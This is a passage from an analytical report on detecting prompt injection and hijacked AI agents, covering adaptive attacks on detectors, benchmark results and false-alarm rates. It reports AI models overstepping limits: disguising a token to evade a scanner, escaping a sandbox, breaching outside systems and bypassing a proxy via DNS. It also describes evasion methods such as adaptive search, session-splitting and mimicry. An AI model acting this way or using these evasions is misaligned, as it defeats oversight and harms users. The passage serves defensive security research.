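This is good evidence that several requests together can reveal an attack even when no single request does. It is weaker evidence for any particular method of correlating them, because Anthropic does not say which signal led to detection or how many legitimate security testers the same signal would flag. Counting requests per account might have been enough, without a model that infers intent. Detection also came after some intrusions had succeeded.

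Detection in this case also depended on who could link the requests. A victim's gateway received only the traffic aimed at that victim, and none of the attackers' instructions to Claude. Anthropic received requests concerning all the targets, but the attackers' own software tracked the overall operation and combined results from many sessions, so Anthropic had to piece the plan together from separate requests.

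### When OpenAI's model evaded a scanner

The same problem can arise without an attacker. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI paused access to the model after employees' use revealed failures that earlier tests had not covered. The model had taken unapproved steps while trying to complete its users' tasks, with no prompt injection involved.

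In one case, the model was working on a problem and discovered that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private. It tried to retrieve them from the system that evaluated submissions, but a scanner detected an authentication token, a secret code that grants access, and blocked the attempt. The model then disguised the token so the scanner no longer recognised it.

This scanner worked roughly like a DLP pattern. It classified the first attempt correctly, but the second contained nothing it could match. Anyone who compared the two attempts could have recognised the second as an evasion, and the model had described it as one in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. OpenAI concludes that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved.

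A fairly simple link between the two attempts might have been enough. A gateway that kept a record of the blocked request could have paused the session's next attempt to reach the same system, or asked the user about it. An auditor that received the model's reasoning could have reached the same verdict from the second attempt alone, without having to infer the model's long-term plan.

In another case, the user told the model to post its results only to Slack, a messaging service. The model was working on a public benchmark whose instructions were to submit results on GitHub. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then followed the benchmark's instructions instead of the user's. This resembles an indirect injection, since text the model read during the task overrode the user's request, but the benchmark's writers were giving participants ordinary directions. A task check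 with access to the user's restriction could have flagged the public post regardless of why the model made it.

OpenAI responded by adding a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory for signs that the model is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm is false. OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions better on long tasks and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing.

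To test the monitoring, OpenAI reran a small set of internal tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones, but it gives no recall or false positive rate. The model did not always attempt the same action in the reruns, so the before-and-after comparison is inexact. OpenAI also reports no serious evasion in the several weeks after it restored limited access, but the retraining may account for some of that.

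Calling the missed actions "low-severity" is debatable. In one, the model logged in to other machines in its user's area without a good reason and tried to reach machines belonging to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran. Little harm resulted, but a company that wants to know whether an agent stays within its permissions would count both as failures.

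### Two later incidents at OpenAI

In July 2026, many OpenAI agents undergoing cybersecurity tests shared discoveries on an improvised message board and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that on 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run failed to reach a public chatbot through the web proxy but reached it through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. Neither incident was a prompt injection, because no outsider had planted instructions, although some agents in July did act on messages left by other agents.

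The September failure shows why correctly blocking a request at the gateway may not be enough. The proxy blocked the direct request, but a second route, through DNS, was open, and the proxy had no traffic to inspect there. A monitor that received both attempts could have connected them.

At the time of the July incident, OpenAI had monitors that review models' reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI used what it learned in the investigation to improve the monitors' recall for this kind of behaviour, and it does not say how they would have performed without that hindsight.

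OpenAI's staff also had not connected what different teams knew. In late May, one team noticed that an agent was using the message board, and also noticed some forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or understand its importance. A trace linking every agent's steps would not have solved this on its own, because someone still had to recognise that the two teams were dealing with the same activity.

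### Product or information

The older tools differ from runtime detection mostly in the information they combine, and less in the kind of product they are. For every session, an agent gateway could keep the employee's request, the source of each text and the earlier calls. It could then hold the invoice message by applying the two-flag rule or using a task checker. This would be runtime detection, even if the product's maker still called it a gateway. Conversely, a runtime monitor with the company's payroll table could stop the budget spreadsheet.

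For the invoice attack, runtime detection uses facts that a gateway scoring single messages doesn't use, though a gateway may be able to receive them. A company that already runs all its agents through a gateway may be better off adding state and task information there than buying a separate system, but the gateway would then store employees' requests and the contents of private documents for the length of a session.

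Location still matters because a product can correlate only the information that reaches it, and adding features to a customer's gateway cannot supply the rest. In EchoLeak, the retrieval happened inside Microsoft's service, and a customer's gateway received only the last connection. Anthropic could link GTG-1002's requests across targets, but the victims could not. OpenAI could read its own model's reasoning, which a company using an outside provider's model may not receive in full.

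Monitoring inside the provider's systems can have gaps too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, and a trajectory monitor can't connect actions it never receives. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

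A buyer can check whether a product combines DLP rules with checks on the task or the source of a request by running two harmless tests in a test account. In the first, an outside tester emails a polite request for a dummy contract, and an employee asks the assistant only to summarize her invoices. In the second, she asks it to send a consultant a budget file containing invented payroll records that the company has registered with its DLP software. If the assistant obeys the tester's email and tries to send the contract, a product that blocks only the budget file is applying DLP rules in a new place. One that blocks only the contract is checking the task or the source of the request but lacks the company's rules about sensitive data.

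## Whether detectors hold against attackers who adapt

A product that passes both harmless tests has stopped only one wording of one email. An attacker can keep rewording the email, building on whichever version comes closest to working. Most of the detection rates in the earlier sections don't account for this, because researchers measured them on attacks that nobody had adapted to the detector.

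### Why a fixed test set overstates protection

A fixed test set is a sample of the attacks known when it was built. Developers usually train detectors on similar samples, so a high score mainly shows that a detector recognises familiar attacks. Attackers have no reason to limit themselves to those. If a detector misses 2.5% of the test attacks, an attacker will look for more text like the attacks it missed.

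In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations measured how much more often attacks can succeed when they are adapted to their target. One target was Meta SecAlign, the model that did best in the AgentDyn comparison. Its developers had reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but attacks adapted to the model succeeded 96% of the time.

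Old attacks can also make a useless defence look perfect. AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence in place, so a detector that never raised an alarm would still score a 0% attack success rate on this test. When Nasr and colleagues used a program to search for better attacks, the attacks it found succeeded in 75% of the scenarios.

### What repeated attempts do to a miss rate

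The larger version of PromptGuard 2 missed 2.5% of the jailbreaks in Meta's English test. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 92% chance of getting at least one past the detector (1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰). Reducing that chance to 5% would require a miss rate of about 0.05%.

But real attempts are not independent. A classifier gives the same text the same score every time, so an attacker gains nothing by resending it, and some targets are much harder than others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with 100.

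Differences between scenarios could explain the gap. Suppose each attempt succeeds 10% of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the other half. A single attempt then succeeds 5% of the time on average, but repeated attempts can never break more than half of the scenarios.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failure. An attacker who does learn may need far fewer attempts than it predicts.

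### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injections. The defences included special prompts, models trained to resist attacks, text filters, and two methods, DataSentinel and MELON, that keep something secret from the attacker.

In the automated attack on the text filters, a language model proposed versions of an injection, software ran each one against the defended agent, and the model received the results before proposing more. The attack could make up to 800 attempts in each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. After each attempt, it also received the filter's score and verdict, which a stranger sending an email would not have. The researchers allowed this to test whether anyone could break a defence, however much access and computing power that took.

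The table gives their results for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with GPT-5 Mini in the last column for comparison. The median covers only scenarios where the search succeeded.

| Defence | Utility, no attack | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Median attempts needed | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
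| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% |

PIGuard resisted best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. Some of its resistance may come from flagging a lot of text. PromptGuard hardly affected ordinary tasks but did little to stop the attacks. It reduced even the fixed attack's success rate only from 30% to 26%, whereas Meta found a reduction of more than half on its recorded runs. The two tests used different agents and may have used different thresholds.

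Many of the successful injections neither looked harmful nor openly told the agent to disregard its user. According to Nasr and colleagues, a detector that saw such text out of context could not flag it without raising many more false alarms. Meta had accepted this trade-off when it narrowed PromptGuard 2 to explicit jailbreak techniques.

A search that had no information about MELON succeeded against it in 76% of the scenarios on Llama 3.3 70B. Rewording alone should help an attacker less against MELON, because it inspects actions, but the search had by chance produced injections that worked in the agent's real run and not in MELON's masked one. An attacker with full knowledge of the defence reached 95%. The MELON figures in the table probably also come from the informed attack, since the same set of results gives 95% for Llama.

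DataSentinel's developers trained it against attackers who adapt and reported that it missed almost no attacks. Nasr and colleagues then trained a model to attack it. DataSentinel labelled all the resulting injections clean. They diverted the target model to a different task, which it performed with over 80% accuracy.

More than 500 people also took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but the organisers did not tell them which defences they faced. People and the search program both attempted 29 of the same scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each of them, while the search succeeded in 69% and the best individual in 75%.

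Most individual submissions failed. With MELON in place, their success rate fell for five of six models, in one case from 11.1% to 0.4%. With PromptGuard, it rose for five of six models, probably because of differences in who attempted each challenge. Each comparison used only one pair of tasks.

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful as one layer of defense, because they are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated attacks. As the fixed-attack column shows, PIGuard and MELON both reduced the success rate from 30% to zero. The researchers did not test CaMeL, because its plan does not depend on the injected text, so their attacks would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios.

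### Attack success against agents in 2026

Most of the models in those tests date from 2025, and many newer ones resist injections much better. The results below come from three tests and can be compared only within the same test.

| Model and test | Attempts allowed | Product safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
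| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | Not given | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | Not given | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | Not given | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | Not given | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Google DeepMind test | 150 | Off | 13% |
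| Gemini 4 Argon, Google DeepMind test | 320 | Off | 34% |

VentureBeat took the Opus 4.6 figures from Anthropic's system card of February 2026. A single figure for a model can mislead a buyer, because Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a constrained coding environment but failed most of the time when it operated a screen. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes the Gray Swan comparison from the Opus 5 system card. In September, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in its own system card, without the extra safeguards used in Anthropic's products. But Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model in Anthropic's comparison.

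*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the public contests Gray Swan runs to collect attacks. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and then gave the user an answer that concealed it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every model, successes grew roughly in line with attempts, so the participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked.

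Attackers in the contest were unusually well informed because they could read the conversation leading up to the injection and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks rather than an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

Fewer than 1% of the attacks saved from the contest succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, at Google DeepMind, wanted to know whether the models had become robust or could resist only the old attacks.

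They built an attacker from 16 AI agents that work in pairs, share notes and can look up one another's best attempts. In each of 100 simulated scenarios, the attacker must get the target to make one particular tool call unrelated to the user's request. In one scenario, a user books a tutoring session, and the injection has to make the agent record a set of vital signs. The tool call is harmless in itself, so the target cannot rely on recognising a dangerous action to spot the attack.

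When Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, attacked itself, it succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and 34% within 320. Against three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, attacks succeeded in 95% to 99% of scenarios within 150 attempts. This test may be easier for the attacker than one that requires theft, because its goals are harmless, and Google DeepMind switched off the separate injection defences that normally surround Gemini. Even so, a model that resists nearly all the saved attacks can be much weaker against new ones.

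Stronger attacking models succeeded much more often. Weaker models broke at most about 3% of the scenarios against Argon within 150 attempts. The success rate against the older Gemini 3.8 Flash was 27% when the same model attacked it and 66% when Argon did. A robustness figure can therefore go out of date as attackers get access to better models, even if the product doesn't change.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

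### Hiding the detector's scores

The search on the text filters used scores that a real attacker might not have. Withholding those scores should slow an attacker down, but the contest suggests that it would not be enough, since people broke the defences without knowing what they were.

In a related experiment, Kurakin and colleagues hid or revealed the target model's reasoning. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker, hiding the reasoning reduced the attack success rate within 150 attempts from 39% to 27% against Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 8% to zero against Argon. Against two older models, the difference was only two percentage points. This suggests that hiding the reasoning helps most when the target is already hard to attack.

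A detector that anyone can download is also hard to keep secret. An attacker can run a private copy of PromptGuard, use its scores to revise an injection until it passes, and send the company only that version. To do the same with a hosted detector such as Model Armor, the attacker would need an account with the provider, and the provider might notice the repeated testing. In both cases, the company's own threshold and policies remain private.

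### Limiting attempts

Limiting the number of attempts looks promising in theory. Opus 5's failure rate on the Gray Swan benchmark was a tenth as high when attackers had one attempt as when they had 15. Outsiders who attack by email also get little feedback, because they usually find out what the agent did only if the attack works.

A limit on attempts would have to be low to be useful. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the median number of attempts before a success was between 13 and 110 for every combination of model and defence. An attacker can spread that many emails over several addresses and weeks.

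The detector's alarms could help enforce a limit on attempts. If a detector misses 2.5% of independent attempts, it will raise 39 alarms on average before its first miss. A company that investigated the first few could block the sender, or at least warn employees, well before that. This advantage disappears if the attacker practises elsewhere, for example on a personal subscription to the same assistant.

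Attackers can also carry what they learn from one target to the next. Kurakin and colleagues tested this with Argon attacking Gemini 3.8 Flash. Argon broke 65% of the scenarios within 150 attempts when it started each one with no record of earlier successes, and 95% when it could save successful strategies and reuse them in later ones. Limiting each customer's attempts would not prevent this, although a provider that collected attempts from all its customers might recognise the pattern.

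### Retraining on new attacks

Retraining has helped the models that agents run on resist attacks. SecurityWeek reports that in one email scenario, an automated adaptive attack succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained on generated attacks. Google DeepMind (2025) said the training had little effect on normal tasks, but warned that no model is completely immune. In tests by Nasr and colleagues later that year, the search succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario.

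Safeguards around a model can improve in the same way. Anthropic tested its browser agent with an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. With Opus 4.5, 8.0% of the attacks succeeded against the model alone. The company's old safeguards lowered that only to 7.6%, but its improved ones lowered it to 1.4%. These rates count individual attacks, so the share of environments that the attacker eventually broke could be higher.

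How developers retrain also matters. Nasr and colleagues cite research on image classifiers in which training on a fixed set of attacks gave little lasting protection. Lasting gains came from generating new attacks against the current version of the model throughout training. OpenAI's GPT-Red similarly uses an attacking model to train a defending language model. DataSentinel's failure shows that such training does not guarantee protection against later attacks that use methods the developers did not include.

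A detector's developers therefore have to keep finding attacks after release. Google says its testers continually look for new injections in its Workspace products and its engineers update the defences. Buyers may learn more from when a detector was last updated and how it was tested than from its recall at launch.

### Combining detectors that fail differently

Multiplying two detectors' miss rates overstated their joint protection even on Meta's recorded attacks. An adaptive attacker makes the overstatement worse by looking for text that both detectors miss. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several guardrails combined.

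Adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time against the Meta SecAlign model alone. Adding a detector lowered the success rate to 95% with PromptGuard, 84% with MELON and 64% with PIGuard. None of these combinations would keep out a persistent attacker.

Complete commercial systems may do better. Kurakin and colleagues used the open model GLM-5.3 to attack Gemini 3.6 Flash through Google's cloud service with its injection defences on. They broke 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 attempts, while an existing public attack tool broke two. In their own simulated scenarios, the same Gemini model without those defences failed about 90% of the time against GLM-5.3. That test allowed 150 attempts and used harmless goals, so the difference does not measure how much the defences contributed.

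The most useful addition to a text detector is probably a control that ignores wording, such as a list of approved recipients.

### Attacks on action and trajectory checks

Checks on actions have an advantage against attackers who adapt. An attacker can phrase a request in countless ways, but can't steal the contracts unless the agent sends them somewhere. The best result for such a check against adaptive attacks is AttriGuard's 6.6% attack success rate, but its developers designed those attacks themselves. MELON also looked strong in its developers' tests until outside researchers attacked it.

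How hard an injection is for a checker to catch depends partly on the attacker's goal. In the scenarios from Kurakin and colleagues, the attacker's tool call comes from a different subject area from the user's task. A checker that compares a tutoring booking with a record of vital signs should detect the mismatch easily, although the study did not include such a checker. Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions close to the agent's current work. In one scenario, a user asks for help finding urgent emails, and the injection gets the agent to mark an important deadline as read. Marking emails as read is a normal part of sorting a mailbox, so a task check could easily allow it.

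Good attackers also make an unwanted call look like something the user's task requires. Kurakin and colleagues found that Argon did this better than weaker attacking models. The same pretext could mislead an auditor that reads the agent's explanation.

Security researchers met this problem with the system-call detectors that followed Stephanie Forrest's work, which learned which sequences of calls were usual. In 2002, David Wagner and Paolo Soto described mimicry attacks, in which an intruder does damage through a sequence that the detector has learned to treat as normal.

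A model such as DriftNet could be open to the same kind of attack, because it also learns what normal and hijacked sequences look like. But the attacker has less control over an agent than Wagner and Soto's intruder had over a program. The intruder could choose each system call, whereas an attacker who plants an email can only ask the agent to act. A longer, more elaborate request gives the agent more chances to refuse or make a mistake.

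Rules based on where data came from are less vulnerable to mimicry. For example, adding harmless steps to the invoice attack would not clear either flag in the two-flag rule. An attacker would need a mislabelled tool or a way to send data that the rule does not cover.

The published results described earlier for AlignmentCheck, AgentTracer and DriftNet do not establish how well these systems resist attackers who adapt, because nobody had tailored the attacks to the detectors. A proper test would let the attacker see the detector's verdict after each complete run and revise the injection. It would count an attack as successful only if the agent reached the attacker's goal before any alarm.

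Attackers can also evade a detector that reviews one trajectory at a time by splitting an attack into separate sessions. In an example Kurakin and colleagues cite from David Glukhov and colleagues (2024), listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are all routine administrative jobs, but together they can amount to a ransomware attack. A detector needs records from all three sessions to identify the attack, and even then the same steps could be part of a legitimate backup.

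### What the theory rules out

Some computer scientists argue that no amount of testing and retraining could produce a perfect filter. Their arguments rest on different assumptions, and none establishes a minimum failure rate for a particular product.

Sarah Ball and colleagues argued in 2025 that an attacker could in principle evade a filter that has less computing power than the model it guards. The attacker would disguise a request so that recovering its meaning takes more computation than the filter can do, but not more than the model can do. The filter then could not distinguish the disguised request from a harmless one. The argument assumes that certain cryptographic problems are hard to solve, and that the model will decode the request and follow it. It shows that some models cannot have a reliable filter that uses less computing power than they do, but not how many real products are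 like this. A company could also reject any text its filter cannot interpret, though this would block some legitimate work.

Glukhov and colleagues made a different argument in 2023, based on undecidability. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer every case correctly. Whether an arbitrary program will ever produce a given kind of output is undecidable, and a language model can write or describe programs. So no filter could correctly classify every possible output by what it means or does. This argument only rules out a perfect filter, one that never blocks a harmless output and never allows a harmful one. Real filters can avoid the hardest cases by limiting a program's running time or refusing programs they cannot assess.

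The broadest claim comes from NIST, the US standards institute. In June 2026, it announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". The proof's author is Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist there. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved. The argument runs as follows:

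1. Choose a large number n, and consider the claim that every program that outputs a certain forbidden prompt is longer than n bits. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts but only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, so the claim is true of some prompts.
2. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of this claim for one of them. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all proofs until it found that prompt, and output it.
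3. This search program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write. For a large enough n, the whole program is shorter than n bits.
4. A program shorter than n bits would then output a prompt that no such program can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker cannot verify the claim for any of these prompts.

This shows that a checker cannot prove some true statements about forbidden prompts. Vassilev concludes that some prompts will evade any policy, but the proof does not establish this. The unprovable statement is about the length of programs, and a filter can block a prompt without settling it. The proof also uses only prompts that the policy already blocks. A filter that blocked every prompt would be useless, but no prompt could evade it, even if there were true statements it could not prove.

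Vassilev's discussion of language supports the conclusion better. A request to explain how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief, and the words alone may not show which. Injection detectors have the same problem with polite emails. This ambiguity is a reason to expect errors from any filter that must let useful text through, but it does not prove mathematically that an attacker can always exploit them. His paper also deals with prompts entered through a system's main interface and mostly discusses jailbreaks, so it applies less directly to instructions hidden in tool outputs.

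NIST recommends that organisations keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails when they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover when an attack succeeds. This advice does not depend on the proof. Vassilev describes the goal as making new exploits cost more than attackers can afford. PromptGuard achieved very little by that standard in the tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, where it raised the median number of attempts from 13 to 21.

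## Whether alarms can be acted on

A detector can catch nearly every attack and still be little use if most of its alarms are false. Attacks are probably rare among ordinary tool outputs, so even a small error rate on harmless text can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Critics of detection expect security staff to stop reading the alarms. Defenders reply that software can respond to most alarms without involving a person, provided that a false alarm causes little disruption.

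### Ten injections in a million tool outputs

Suppose a company's agents receive a million tool outputs a day, ten of which contain an injection. Its detector has 97.5% recall, the same as PromptGuard 2 achieved on Meta's jailbreak test, and a 1% false positive rate. On average it flags 9.75 of the injections and about 10,000 harmless outputs, so roughly one alarm in a thousand is real. At a minute per alarm, checking one day's alarms would take 21 analysts about eight hours.

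Precision, the share of alarms that are real, is πr / (πr + (1 − π)f), where π is the share of outputs with an injection, r is recall and f is the false positive rate. For half the alarms to be real, πr must equal (1 − π)f, which here requires f to be about 0.00001 × 0.975, or roughly 1 in 100,000. Raising recall to 100% would add only one real alarm every four days.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about computer networks. In his example, a small installation produces a million log records a day, about 20 of which come from intrusions. Even if a detector flagged all of those, a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would make a third of its alarms false. Axelsson assumed that operators might tolerate half of alarms being false, but studies of power stations and factories suggested that most would have lost faith in the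 system by that point.

Current tests are too small to show that a detector's false alarm rate is as low as 1 in 100,000. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) ran fifteen detectors on harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo and τ-bench, a benchmark for customer service agents. The larger PromptGuard 2 model flagged 0.6% of 339 AgentDojo outputs and none of 1,533 from τ-bench. But a detector with a true false alarm rate of 0.2% would also have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 1,533. At a million harmless outputs a day, that rate would produce 2,000 false alarms. Supporting a rate of 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence would take about 300,000 harmless outputs with no false alarms.

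Some detectors did far worse. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the AgentDojo outputs and 66.9% of the τ-bench outputs, but only 1.2% of ordinary business emails. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message confirming that a password had been updated. A company therefore needs to measure false alarms on its own agents' tool outputs.

False alarms add up over a task. A detector with a 1% false positive rate and independent errors would flag at least one output in 39.5% of harmless 50-step trajectories (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Real errors tend to cluster, which lowers this figure somewhat. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of Liu's AgentDojo outputs, and the tasks had about 3.5 outputs each. If the errors had been independent, about 70% of tasks of that length would have had at least one flagged output, but the measured share was 59.8%.

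### How common injections are

The calculation depends heavily on the assumed attack rate. If one output in 100 contained an injection, about half of the same detector's alarms would be real.

For an April 2026 study, Google searched for injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month. It looked for known phrases, used Gemini to assess the matches, and had people check the results. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Most of the injections Google found were unsophisticated, and many were pranks or attempts to promote a business.

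Google gave no absolute rate, so the increase can't be used in the calculation. The archive leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, including the email and shared documents that office agents read. A search for known phrases also misses injections worded differently. The study did not measure how often agents visited the affected pages or obeyed the instructions.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the same archive and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million addresses. This is close to the assumed ten per million, but the agreement is a coincidence, because an agent's tool outputs are not a random sample of web pages.

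Website operators had placed about 81% of these injections on their own sites, often to confuse or turn away AI crawlers. About 45% were in HTTP headers, technical information that is sent with a page but would not reach an agent that receives only the page's text. The affected pages were on only 285 hosts. Some companies' agents might never visit any of these hosts, but agents that read job applications from strangers all day might encounter many more injections.

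Only 43% of the search's matches were real injections, and most of the rest were harmless uses such as tutorials. That is still far better than one in a thousand, because few ordinary pages contain phrases like "ignore previous instructions". But the search would miss the polite email in the invoice attack. A company can often get fewer false alarms by looking only for blatant attacks, but it will then miss the others.

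Successful injections are even rarer. When Khodayari and colleagues tested 13 models on pages with injections, the models followed the injected instructions at most 8% of the time. A detector that looks for hijacked agents therefore has fewer real cases to find than one that looks for injected text.

### Cheap checks before expensive ones

Staged screening uses a check that needs little compute to decide which items get one that needs more. Claude Code's action classifier runs the same model in both stages and changes only the final instruction. Anthropic tells the first stage to answer yes or no and to err on the side of blocking. In Anthropic's test, this stage flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions. The second stage reviews only flagged actions and reasons before it decides, which reduced the false positive rate to 0.4%. It can reuse most of the first stage's processing because the rest of the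 input is the same.

The second stage also allowed some actions that it should have blocked. For actions that went beyond what users wanted, the miss rate rose from 6.6% after the first stage to 17% after both. The system blocks an action only if both stages flag it, so a miss by either stage lets it through.

In the example with a million outputs, a second stage that cleared the same proportion of false alarms would reduce them from 10,000 to about 470. One analyst could check the remaining alarms in a day, although fewer than ten would be real. This estimate is rough because Anthropic's figures are for actions and the example concerns text.

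How much a company saves depends on how many items reach the expensive second stage. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) found that only 32.56% of traffic skipped that stage in one system. MCP-Guard is a similar system, and its developers say over 90% of traffic skips its second stage, but they don't report a measured rate. The 2026 study also compared six earlier works, of which only three gave a usable false positive rate, each measured under different conditions.

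### Delay and computing cost

Meta measured PromptGuard 2 on an A100, an Nvidia data-centre processor, at 92.4 milliseconds per 512 tokens for the larger model and 19.3 for the smaller. At those speeds, scanning a million 512-token outputs takes about 26 hours of processor time with the larger model and 5.4 with the smaller. Two processors could scan that many outputs a day with the larger model if they arrived evenly.

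Auditing with a large language model takes much longer. The two AlignmentCheck calls in the example from Chennabasappa and colleagues averaged about 1.2 seconds. At that rate, checking a million actions a day would keep an average of about 14 checks running at once. Two calls are too few for a reliable average, and the delay also depends on the auditing model and the length of the history.

Delays can grow when many requests arrive together. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports tests of a guardrail for agents on a single processor, with inputs of up to 4,096 tokens. At least 90% of calls finished within 100 milliseconds at every load tested, but the slowest 1% took longer than that once the load reached 30 requests a second. A buyer should ask for the slowest times at peak load as well as the average, because an agent that waits for a check at every step will encounter some slow checks during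 a long task.

Staging reduces the average delay too. Meta's CodeShield, which scans code that agents write, resolves about 90% of inputs in a first pass that takes roughly 60 milliseconds. The rest go to a more thorough scan that takes about 300 milliseconds.

### One verdict for a whole trajectory

Scoring whole trajectories gives a detector fewer chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose the million outputs come from 20,000 tasks of 50 steps each, and ten tasks contain an injection. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of tasks would raise about 200 false alarms a day instead of 10,000. With the same recall, about one alarm in 21 would be real.

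But a 1% false positive rate is hard to achieve on whole trajectories. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tests AlignmentCheck on recorded sessions from AgentDojo and on the artificial ones in AgentDrift, then calculates its precision for a company where 2% of sessions are successful attacks.

| Auditing model | Sessions | Attacks flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
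|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

Even in the best row, two of every three alarms would be false. A 2% attack rate is 40 times the rate in the example of 20,000 tasks, and at that lower rate, precision in the best row would be about 1%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 raised far fewer false alarms than Llama on AgentDojo but more on AgentDrift. A company therefore can't assume that a newer auditing model will solve the problem.

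Precision also depends on what the harmless sessions look like. One of the simpler detectors in the study had a precision of 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary tasks, but 3.9% when they all resembled attacks. Raising the threshold does not always help. Pinjari and Saint-Germain report that 12 of DriftNet's 14 false alarms had scores above 0.99.

### Thresholds based on harm, and baselines

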